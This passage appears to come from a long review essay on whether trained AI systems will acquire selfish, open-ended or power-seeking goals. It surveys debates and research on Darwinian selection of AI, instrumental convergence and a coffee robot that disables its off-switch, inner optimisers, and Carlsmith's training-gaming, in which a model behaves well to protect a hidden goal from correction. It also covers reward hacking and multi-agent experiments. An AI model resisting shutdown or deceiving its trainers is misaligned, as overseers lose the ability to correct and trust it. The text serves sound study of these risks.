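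Both arguments assume that natural selection does not act on AI systems. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks that it does, because AI systems differ from one another, some get copied more than others, and the copies resemble the originals. These are the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks expects the outcome to be selfish, power-seeking systems. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, replies that dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich therefore think that the important question is who controls reproduction. In their view, AI systems do not reproduce on their own under blind selection. GPT-4, for example, did not compete in the wild to produce GPT-5. They expect that AI systems would "go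 feral" and develop animal-like drives if they began to copy themselves unsupervised and compete for computing time and money.

They admit that domesticated does not mean safe, since people also breed dogs to fight. Breeders also don't always understand what they are breeding. Potato growers sometimes produced a poisonous variety by accident because a dormant gene had become active again. The potato seems a better analogy than the dog for a trait that nobody selected for and that goes unnoticed until it does harm.

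A clever system might also work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the deception cannot explain how the selfishness began. They are right, but the selfishness could have begun in some other way, and hiding it would then protect it. They set aside this kind of deception because it isn't Darwinian, and they don't cover instrumental convergence, so their argument rebuts only one of the reasons to expect selfish AI systems.

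In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, one of the institutions involved. The excerpt from their abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* mentions automated searches for better prompts and models, and agents that deploy themselves. Boudry notes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that they too distinguish between cases in which people control reproduction and cases in which selection arises without human control. He and the three researchers disagree mainly about how near the second kind is.

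They also disagree about deception. The three wrote in a reply to Boudry that it already emerges from training. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that training produces only the appearance of deception, just as a chatbot that professes undying love shows only the appearance of love. He argues that a deployed language model has nothing at stake, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone, unlike a moth with misleading wing patterns, whose genes spread if the trick works. That may be true after deployment, but training strengthens behaviour that fools the people scoring it, as with the claw that only seemed to grasp a ball.

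Boudry thinks that much of the debate confuses two meanings of "goal". One is the drives of an evolved creature, which hold in every context and come with a sense of self and a deep impulse to preserve it. The other is the narrow, short-sighted targets of a digital system, which has no self to preserve. But a paperclip maximiser would fit neither description, because its goal would hold in every context, yet it would preserve itself only as a means of making paperclips.

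### Persistence

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Eric Drexler (2025), an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, compares what evolution and machine learning select. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and an organism that dies passes on no more genes. Machine learning selects parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, designs that learn efficiently, and training methods and datasets that give useful results. Drexler points out that none of these criteria favours a system for continuing to exist.

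An AI system can therefore do without much that an organism needs. It doesn't have to reproduce or last, because engineers can copy it, start it for a job and stop it afterwards. A single product may consist of dozens of models that run briefly and disappear, and many copies of a model can share what each has learned without any one copy surviving. Drexler accepts that longer tasks will require lasting memory and skills, but he thinks knowledge can persist without a self that wants to persist. He calls the usual result responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone prompts it or gives it a role. On his account, training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or even at all.

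Drexler's original title overstated his argument, and he has since renamed the essay. The revised version, *The Resource Frame* (January 2026), accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways. It denies only that current training makes survival the basis of everything a system does, the way it is for animals. Drexler expects what he calls contingent agency, in which self-preserving behaviour comes from particular conditions such as the training method, the training text or a design that keeps goals active. Since developers choose these conditions, he thinks they can change them.

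He adds that his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous agent, while he need only show that some designs don't. That is a fair point against people who think disaster is inevitable, but those who think it is only likely have less to prove and can ask which designs companies will choose.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thinks a machine can have a reason to protect itself without any survival drive, evolved or otherwise. When LeCun posted his article with Zador on Facebook in 2019, Russell objected in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces those comments.

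Russell described a toy decision problem in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person would switch the robot off on the way with probability p. The robot's expected reward is then 1 − p if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore better whenever p is above 0, and the robot needs no hatred or love of power to choose it.

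Zador replied that in reality attacking people would be risky, because they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If an attack has a probability q of preventing the robot from getting the coffee, its chance of success is 1 − q, and attacking is worthwhile only if q is smaller than p. He added that an all-powerful robot would have countless other options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. If Zador is right, the robot is less likely to attack people, but it still has a reason to keep itself running.

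LeCun gave five answers. First, the robot loses its interest in survival once it has delivered the coffee. Second, only a fool would give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. Third, the machine's makers would keep a way to add to its objective if it behaved badly. Fourth, any machine is vulnerable to physical attack. Fifth, a second machine with similar computing resources, built only to neutralise the first, would win because specialised machines always beat general ones.

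Russell's example of a robot whose goal is to get one cup of coffee shows that a machine could have a reason to protect itself even if it had neither evolved nor been given a survival instinct. But the robot has that reason for only a few minutes, and nothing in the example gives it a longer-term goal. To show that a machine would go on protecting itself indefinitely, Russell would need to give it a goal that does not run out.

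LeCun's second answer assumes that the people who build a machine choose its objective, and choose sensibly. Russell replied that people already build machines with the wrong objectives all the time, and gave the example of social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing this several years earlier. Russell took this as proof that the company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. LeCun saw the change as the ordinary correction of a mistake, and compared the mistake to the lack of seat belts in early cars.

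Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, concluded that the dispute came down to whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objective and what they want from it. He suspected that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success, whereas Russell would not take that risk with human survival. Bengio could not rule out that future systems might foil attempts to set their objectives. He also worried that greedy people might deliberately release dangerous systems.

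LeCun also said that essentially no AI system in 2019 was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it then did its task without regard to the training objective. He said such a system could not devise new strategies in the real world. This is less true now, because language-model agents do devise strategies, whatever they may be pursuing.

In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, considers the whole exchange confused. He thinks the participants should have debated how likely it is, given the objectives a system might have, that seeking power is the best policy or that the system will learn to seek it. Russell set his robot's objective by hand, so we can't tell from his example what objective a trained system would learn.

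### Rewards without an end, and agents that plan

The simplest way to train open-ended behaviour is to use rewards that never run out. Developers might let a program keep collecting points, with no final state and no penalty for taking longer. The video-game programs mentioned earlier did this, going round in circles to collect rewards, but their behaviour had no effect outside the game. Developers could similarly train a far more capable system on work that is never finished, such as running a company. LeCun's advice about safeguards applies to both cases because people choose the reward or the task, but it is harder to guard against a goal that nobody chose.

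*AGI safety from first principles* divides goal-directed agency into six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
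- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- Coherence: it works as a whole towards the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satellite navigation system is slightly consequentialist, because it routes drivers around traffic jams. A system that only answers questions might work without planning, or without preferences about outcomes. A person with two conflicting wishes lacks some coherence, and so might an AI system whose parts work toward conflicting goals.

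Ngo, who drew up the list, expects these traits to develop only if training selects for them, not simply because a system is intelligent. The human visual system, for example, does very useful processing without being particularly goal-directed. He also mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills people find most complex are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. A machine that does scientific research might therefore be easier to build than one that has desires, which are deeply ingrained in animals. Drexler could agree with Ngo up to this point.

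But Ngo also gives reasons why training might well select for agency. In a complex environment, an agent that considers the distant effects of its actions will generally do better, so training will favour it. Competition adds to this pressure, because each agent must adapt to opponents that try to disrupt its plans. Developers also have a commercial motive to build agents, since a system that can work out how to do a job is more useful than one that needs specific training for every step. This last prediction has held up well, as companies now sell agents that plan, run code and try something else when their first attempt fails. Those agents show planning and flexibility, but they are weaker evidence of scale, because an agent can plan an afternoon's work well without having any goals for next year.

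### Searches inside a trained system

A system that plans well might rely on a large stock of habits, or it might search for plans as it goes. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. When training produces an optimiser, there are two searches. The learning algorithm searches through possible settings of the network for those that score well on the trainers' measure. The resulting network then searches through possible actions for those that score well on its own objective.

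This could happen without anyone intending it. If the training tasks vary enough, a network that can search for a new plan may score better than one that has memorised responses, and training will then favour the network that searches. But the standard it uses to judge plans may not be the intended goal, as in the red-door maze, and that standard may have no stopping point even if every training task was short.

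Ngo finds the definition promising but has two doubts. The meaning of "represented" is unclear, because nobody knows what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also doesn't distinguish a planner, such as a person, from a simple process such as gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm, which improves a network through many small adjustments.

A sceptic can add that an open-ended inner objective would have to do at least as well in training as simpler rules of thumb, survive any penalty for wasted computation, and still guide the system after the episode ended. These obstacles are serious if the objective makes the system behave oddly during training, but much less so if it leads to the same actions as the intended goal on every training task, because training then has nothing to penalise except any extra computation.

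The claw and the circling game programs show that training can strengthen the wrong behaviour, but neither is evidence of a network that searches for ways to meet an open-ended objective of its own. The case that training can produce such a network still rests mainly on reasoning about what training would favour.

### Which motives survive training

A motive affects a system's scores only through the behaviour it causes, so three versions of a model could get the same training scores with different motives. One might aim to help the user, another might aim for a high score, and the third might aim for something it can get only later and give good answers so that its developers will not change it. Which version training produces depends on the motives the model started with, how easily small adjustments can lead from one motive to another, and whether any of the training tasks would make the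 three behave differently. Training will tend to weaken a motive that regularly lowers the score, but a motive that does not lower the score may survive even if it does not raise it.

In *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, Carlsmith uses this kind of reasoning to ask whether trained systems will care about anything that happens after the episode. He defines the episode as the period in which an action's consequences can still affect how training adjusts the model. A beyond-episode goal concerns what happens after that period.

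One argument for expecting training to produce open-ended goals is that goals do not normally come with a time limit. Suppose developers train a model to solve mathematics problems and allow five minutes for each. "Solve this problem" is a natural goal for it to learn, and nothing in that goal makes a solution worthless after six minutes. Making the model indifferent to everything after the deadline would take extra work, and developers may not know how to do it, or may not want to if they plan to use the model for long-term work.

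The opposing argument is that training doesn't directly support open-ended goals and penalises them whenever they get in the way. In Carlsmith's example, a model spends the five minutes it has to solve a problem writing a letter that asks the world to solve it sometime in the next century. Even if the model is right that the letter gives the problem the best chance of being solved, it will get a low score. A model that would like the problem solved eventually but works on solving it now is not penalised.

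A goal without a time limit can still have a stopping point. If the goal is to solve a problem, the model has nothing left to do once someone has solved it, except perhaps check the answer. So even if Carlsmith is right about time limits, trained systems won't necessarily try to get as much as possible of anything. To do that, they would need a goal more like his other example, collecting gold coins over all time.

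Carlsmith is also unsure how a model would measure time. It might count steps in a simulation or words in a conversation, neither of which corresponds neatly to hours and days. A simulation can run at different speeds, and a user may take a week to reply. A model that learned to finish within a hundred clicks would have learned a limit, but not one tied to a particular date. He thinks this makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. On the other hand, a goal can be confined to the episode without involving time. A model might care only whether its answer is honest, not what the answer later causes.

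Developers can try to remove a long-term goal by penalising behaviour that serves it. They could offer the coin-collecting model a choice between coins now and more coins after the episode, and penalise it for choosing the later coins. This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that did understand might take the coins now to protect its long-term goal from correction. Carlsmith calls this training-gaming, and it would make the test misleading when the goal was most dangerous.

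Carlsmith also considers whether training might create a long-term goal because the goal leads to training-gaming and therefore to higher scores. Gradient descent makes only small adjustments, each of which has to improve the score. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the connections in a man's brain until he cares mostly about the distant future instead of spending time with his family. It seems unlikely that any single small adjustment would make that change, but people once thought that eyes could not evolve in small steps either, so he does not rule it out. The path would be easier if the model already had some long-term curiosity among many other motives. If that curiosity happened to improve the scores, training could gradually give it more influence. Carlsmith supports these possibilities with thought experiments, which help to show what training might do but not how often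 it does it.

### Small goals in a larger world

People might eventually use an AI system for larger and longer tasks than developers can train it on, so Ngo doesn't expect training to select directly for worldwide or century-long goals. He expects such goals to develop from smaller ones, as they did in people. Evolution never favoured people for caring about events several centuries later or on the other side of the world, yet some people now spend their lives trying to influence both.

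If evolution selected only for fairly local aims, then the fact that AI systems did not evolve matters less, because evolutionary selection does not by itself explain the widest human ambitions. This weakens the argument that broad goals need a special origin. People's local aims would have had to broaden as they came to understand more of the world. Ngo's explanation is that goals refer to concepts, and concepts extend to new cases. An agent that learned to value a type of object in a simulation might value its counterparts in the real world, where there are far more of them. If training always rewarded an agent for gathering resources, it might learn the goal of gathering as many as possible. Two agents trained to beat each other on a small scale might keep trying to do so on a very large one.

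Ngo's human example is limited because people had language, schools and institutions to help them extend their aims, and because this happened in only one species. Ngo also points out that humans spread across the world without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many individuals each explored a little further or made a slightly better tool. Human expansion is therefore not good evidence that large results come from large goals.

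Reflection might also turn many small motives into one large goal. A system with various habits and impulses involving gold coins might try to make sense of them and decide that it really wanted as many coins as possible for all time. Carlsmith thinks this could happen but warns against assuming it. Many people show little interest in organising their values, and many who do reflect still choose short-term goals. He suspects that some AI safety researchers expect other minds to end up caring about the very distant future because they care about it themselves.

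Sceptics can also point out that current models usually stop once their work seems good enough. There is no obvious limit to how helpful an answer could be, yet a chatbot trained to be helpful ends its answer and waits. If it were trying to be as certain as possible that it had succeeded, it would keep checking. However, current models may stop because they lose track of long tasks, and more capable models with the same values would then continue. Because of this possibility, the behaviour of current models is not strong evidence for either side.

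The best answer to the sceptics is that values also apply to unfamiliar situations. Suppose that astronomers found people on a distant planet who were about to drown in a flood. Neither evolution nor any school has prepared us for this, but many of us would immediately want to help, because the values we have already favour some outcomes over others. Likewise, a capable AI system that discovered a part of the world absent from its training would probably not be indifferent to everything there. It would be a strange coincidence if the system had no preference at all between two quite different outcomes, and even stranger if it could think of nothing better than leaving things exactly as they were.

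This makes it plausible that goals will spread to new situations, but it is less clear that they will become ambitious. A system may slightly prefer one outcome without being willing to do much to bring it about. It may also care mostly about its own conduct. A scrupulously honest person has values that apply on every planet, but they might lead her to do nothing there except tell the truth. How far a system's goals reach in practice therefore depends on what it values and how strongly, not just on whether it prefers some outcomes to others.

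### Aims absorbed from text

Language models also have a connection to human evolution and society that the original argument overlooked. Although they have never competed for mates or inheritances, they learn from text by and about people who did, and who wanted to stay alive, win elections, make money and change the world. Drexler calls this the mimicry channel, and accepts that a model can learn such patterns of behaviour and use them in contexts where they fit.

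Drexler thinks that behaviour learned in this way differs from a foundational drive because it depends on context and developers can modify it. This is a reasonable hope, but an aim learned this way can still be harmful. A model that plays an ambitious agent while it has access to money and computers may do what such an agent would do, and its actions would matter much more to anyone affected than whether the ambition was really its own.

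Models have been observed to produce goal-directed behaviour that resembles the human behaviour in their training text. This resemblance alone does not show that the text gives them a lasting purpose of their own, one that would continue when the prompt changed.

Because AI systems are trained on text written by people, it is hard to argue that they have no social background. But a socially embedded purpose involves depending on other people as well as learning from them. The founder of a company has partners who can leave, employees who can refuse instructions and a bank that can call in its loan. A model can learn the founder's ambition from a biography without depending on any of them.

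## How the range of an agent's goals affects what it learns to do

Developers can train an agent on thousands of tasks without giving it an open-ended goal, because each task may be bounded and the agent may pursue nothing further once it has finished. The number of different goals an agent can serve is therefore separate from how far its own final goals reach. If a system needed an open-ended goal to become widely capable, a system without one would have limited abilities as well as limited goals. But if a system can become widely capable by practising many bounded tasks, or by pursuing one narrow goal in a complicated world, the argument that a system without open-ended goals would remain limited in its effects has to rest entirely on its goals.

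### Scoring an agent across many environments

Legg and Hutter, whose definition of intelligence Jebari and Lundborg cite in disputed wording, turn that definition into a weighted sum in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action from everything the agent has observed, received and done so far.
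- μ is an environment, which gives the probability of each next observation and reward from the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
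- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the last environment and 0 in the others gets 0.125, while a generalist that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525. A specialist in the simplest environment, which has a weight of 1/2, would get 0.5. That is less than this generalist gets, but more than the roughly 0.44 that a generalist scoring 0.5 everywhere would get. The ranking can therefore depend on the weights as well as on how many environments an agent can handle.

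Legg and Hutter apply the measure to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is complex enough that the measure gives it little weight. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, chooses the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. That program would lose every chess game to Deep Blue, but it can learn simple regularities in almost any environment.

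Planning ahead raises the score further. In one of their examples, an agent at a playground can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two turns, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much reward as resting, but an agent that considers only its next reward never climbs.

In one sense, every agent in this framework has the same goal, which is to maximise reward, but different environments reward different behaviour. Legg and Hutter compare this to an animal that always wants treats but may have to do a trick or solve a puzzle to get them. A high score therefore shows that an agent can serve many goals when someone rewards it for doing so, not that it has a broad purpose.

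Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to build a practical test from it. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this justification. The objection has some force, because the environments that matter to people, such as a hospital or a stock market, are complex and would therefore get almost no weight.

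### What an agent must know to meet many goals

Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent performs, but not what it had to learn. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works.

They use "world model" to mean an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another. Other researchers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also applies it to video generators and learned simulators.

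The goals in the theorem are instructions to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Instructions can form a sequence, and the number of instructions in it is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also consist of alternatives, any one of which satisfies it. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chance of completing the repair with its chance of finding the engineer.

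The proof uses an agent's choices to work out what it knows. Suppose a robot can push a hatch that opens with probability p at each push, and it has two ways to succeed. It can press a green button and then see the hatch open at most k times in the next hundred pushes, or press a red button and then see it open more than k times. A competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance, so it presses red when k is low and green when k is high. If it switches at around k = 30, p must be about 0.3. Anyone who watches the robot's choices can recover p this way, so its way of choosing must already contain that information.

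A real agent makes mistakes, so the theorem allows for a failure rate, δ. The agent must achieve every goal of depth n or less with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability of success. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate, so an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001 must still contain an estimate of the probability accurate to within about 0.07. The limit is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error at depth 101 is nearly five times P, so an agent could meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about accidents that happen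 once in a thousand tries.

The result is different for an agent that optimises only for immediate outcomes, which Richens and colleagues call myopic. Even if such an agent is perfect at reaching any desired state at the next step, its choices put no useful limit on the probabilities. They prove this by constructing a myopic agent that is optimal whatever the probability is. Such an agent could still have a world model, but it doesn't need one. The length of an agent's goals therefore matters in a way that their number alone does not, because even a very long list of immediate goals would not require a world model. The proof for agents with longer goals uses only n of the enormous number of possible goals to recover each probability.

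The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent can fully observe it and get from any state to any other. The agent must also have at least two actions and always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, and that the agent need not use it to plan.

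An experiment tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on longer and longer records of random movement. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The models of the environment recovered from the agents were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was far simpler than even a small office.

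*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent with a higher failure rate could toss a coin at every choice and reveal nothing. The paper also uses only goals with two alternatives, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent must be good at.

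Cifuentes extends the result to environments that the agent can't fully see. Even if all the states looked identical to the agent, it would still have to know the probabilities, because the goals refer to the real states. In his proof, the best strategy after the first move is to wander at random until the goal comes about, and the agent may never know that it has succeeded. He notes that the result might fail if the agent were penalized for slowness, as it is in nearly all practical work.

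The assumption that an agent is competent at every goal is harder to defend. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a common type of agent, one that always makes the same choice in the same state. If such an agent is imperfect, then for any fixed standard there is some sufficiently long goal on which it falls short. Small errors compound, so an agent with a relative success rate of 95% at each step would have less than a 1% relative chance of completing a hundred such steps in a row.

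Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. If an agent does well on goals that depend only on a particular transition, it must have an accurate estimate of that transition, whatever it believes about the rest of the world. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 10, their limit on the error is about 0.09, compared with 0.25 from the original theorem. However, their procedure needs the true probability as an input, so researchers can use it to check what an agent knows about a known environment but not to explore an unknown one. Their example is an agent that shops on websites, where a whole task often depends on one step, such as logging in. The agent can be reliable at that step but wrong about most of the site.

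In all these results, the agent receives its goal from outside and could drop it as soon as the task ends. The proofs do not require it to have a final goal of its own, let alone an open-ended one. But they show what an agent must know if it is already competent, not that training on many goals will make it competent.

Richens and colleagues suggest that to do well on a variety of training tasks, an agent has to learn a world model, which it can then use for tasks it never practised. They add that this could explain how imagination, planning and similar abilities arose in nature without special factors such as complex social life, since a lone creature that had to solve simple navigation tasks on the first attempt would need a world model too. This shows that a world model does not require a society, but it does not show how human ancestors acquired theirs. Even a lone creature would also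 need some reason to attempt such a variety of tasks.

### One simple reward in a complicated world

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton suggest that an agent may not need a variety of goals to learn many abilities. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that only tries to get enough food has to recognise good nuts, crack them, plan where to store them, remember the places and perhaps bluff rivals who might steal them. Its goal is simple, but pursuing it in a rich environment requires perception, memory, planning and social skill. Silver and his colleagues conjecture that a sufficiently powerful learning agent with a simple reward could develop general intelligence in this way.

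Some published objections are about evidence. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the claim so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says its defenders repeatedly assert it without offering specific evidence. This is a fair criticism of the squirrel example. A squirrel's abilities help it get food, but that doesn't show that a learning algorithm rewarded only for getting food would learn them in a reasonable time. Those abilities evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and the squirrel is born with much of what it needs for them.

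Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number as the reward. Suppose a kitchen robot can choose between three routines. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for hygiene, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for hygiene, and a balanced one scores 4 on both. If developers combine the two scores using fixed weights that add up to 1, the balanced routine gets 4 and one of the others always gets at least 5, so the robot never chooses the balanced routine, although most owners would prefer it. Silver and his co-authors could reply that the reward need not be a weighted sum. It could be the smaller of the two scores, which is also a single number, and then the balanced routine would get 4 and the others 0. The objection is therefore stronger against the weighted combinations they mention than against single rewards in general.

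Vamplew and colleagues also object that an agent trained on one reward has no basis for adapting when the reward changes. If the robot's owner stopped caring about speed, a robot that had seen only the combined score would have to learn again, while one that tracked speed and hygiene separately could switch almost at once. The researchers conclude that an agent should learn about goals it may have later as well as its current one. They agree with Silver and his co-authors that a single reward can account for learning, knowledge and imitation, but doubt that it can account for transfer to new tasks.

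They also distinguish evolution from the animals it produced. Evolution selects for one thing, reproductive success, but an animal has many drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain. These drives work on different timescales, since pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. Both sides may be right here, because a process with one criterion did lead to general intelligence, but it did so by producing creatures with many goals. This is a reason to worry that training a system on a single simple reward may not keep its goals simple.

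In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that training on human data has reduced the need for AI systems to explore or build world models, and that researchers may have given up something valuable as a result. They expect new agents to learn mainly from their own experience. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts that powerful future systems may learn this way, but strongly disputes their claim that it would be straightforward to make such agents care about people. A single reward that makes an agent capable may still not make it safe.

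### Hide-and-seek

Perhaps the best-known test of a narrow goal with skilled opponents is the game of hide-and-seek described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2019). Teams of simulated hiders and seekers moved around a play area with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step after an initial preparation period, the hiders received +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, the agents got no other reward, not even for touching the objects.

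At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by moving boxes and locking them in place. Some 75 million games later, the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move. After about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not expected. In response, the hiders learned to lock every box first.

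Every advance by one team gave the other a new problem, so the game kept getting harder without anybody designing harder levels. Researchers call this an autocurriculum. It explains why a goal as narrow as staying out of sight led to construction and tool use.

But the skills that made the agents expert at hide-and-seek, learned over hundreds of millions of games, did not transfer well to other tasks. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks that tested memory, counting and building, and compared them with agents that had not played hide-and-seek. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three tasks and no better on the other two, where at least one comparison agent learned faster or did better.

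Researchers have since used self-play to train language models. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small language model by having it play simple two-player games against itself, including a very small version of poker. The model then did better on mathematics tests, although the games contained no mathematics lessons. This is better transfer than the hide-and-seek agents achieved, but the model had already learned from a vast amount of text, and the games may have helped it use mathematics it already knew.

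### XLand

In 2021, by contrast, DeepMind varied the goals as well as the opponents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and games. Each goal was a statement about objects and players, such as that the agent is near a purple sphere or that an opponent is not near a yellow pyramid, and the program could join such statements with "and" or "or". Each agent received its goal and what it could see as inputs, and got a reward whenever the goal was true.

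The agents in the last stage of training played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They practised 3.4 million tasks over 200 billion steps, with each combination of world, game and other players counted as a separate task. The training system continually chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. DeepMind then tested the agents on games kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents earned some reward on nearly every test task that was possible, often by experimenting with objects until the goal was met and then staying put.

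This supports the idea that a wide range of tasks makes ability transfer. The agents could pursue a vast number of goals, but each goal lasted only as long as its game, and the agents didn't need a purpose that covered all of them. However, XLand also had many more worlds than hide-and-seek, and the agents often had rivals or partners, so the experiment can't separate the effect of many goals from that of varied surroundings. All the tasks also involved moving simple objects around, and nothing suggests that the agents could have done a very different kind of task, such as reading a contract.

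DeepMind extended this work in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). After training in an enlarged XLand, its agent AdA could learn to solve unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts, about as fast as a person, without any change to its network. The later SIMA agents follow written instructions in commercial video games. SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, uses a Gemini language model, so it gets much of its general knowledge from text and images rather than from practising generated games.

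### Search without a fixed target

Lehman and Stanley went further and removed the target. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The usual method gave the most offspring to the networks whose robots ended up closest to the exit. Novelty search instead favored networks whose robots ended up somewhere unusual, regardless of where the exit was. A robot's final position counted as more unusual the greater its average distance from the 15 nearest places that earlier or current robots had reached.

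On the harder of the two mazes, the usual method, which rewarded robots for getting close to the exit, found the exit in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search found it in 39. The usual method mostly failed because the maze had dead ends near the exit. Robots went into them and stayed, because leaving meant first moving away from the exit. A robot rewarded for novelty gained nothing from visiting the same dead end again, so it had to go somewhere else. To reach new places, the robots also had to learn to avoid walls and follow corridors.

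When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall, novelty search rarely solved the maze, because the robots could always find somewhere new by wandering further into empty space. Novelty is therefore useful only where the environment makes interesting things easier to find than pointless ones. Novelty is also a selection criterion, even if it is not a target, so the experiment does not show that capable agents can arise from a search without one.

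Later researchers combined novelty with performance. Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites (2015) keeps the best solution of each of many different types, such as the fastest robot that walks on two legs and the fastest that walks on six. They and their colleagues used the method to give a six-legged robot a large repertoire of gaits. When the robot was damaged, it needed only a couple of minutes to find one that still worked. The robot only had to walk, but having many different ways to walk made it far more adaptable.

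### Two meanings of open-endedness

Researchers also use "open-ended" for processes that keep producing new things, which is different from an open-ended goal. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a system open-ended for an observer if it is both novel and learnable. It is novel if, however many of its products the observer has seen, products far enough in the future become harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of its history makes any given later product easier to predict.

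Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if its products keep becoming harder to predict, yet an observer who has seen more of them can predict the next ones better. A television showing static isn't open-ended, because watching it for longer doesn't help anyone predict the next pattern. Neither is a machine that stamps out identical coins, because its products never become harder to predict. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, because its successive versions kept surprising expert players, who could still learn from them. AlphaGo's only goal was to win at Go, so a system can be open-ended by this definition without having an open-ended goal. A system with an open-ended goal can also fail to meet the definition. For example, a program with the goal of making as many identical paperclips as possible might never produce anything new if it already had a perfect machine for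 making them.

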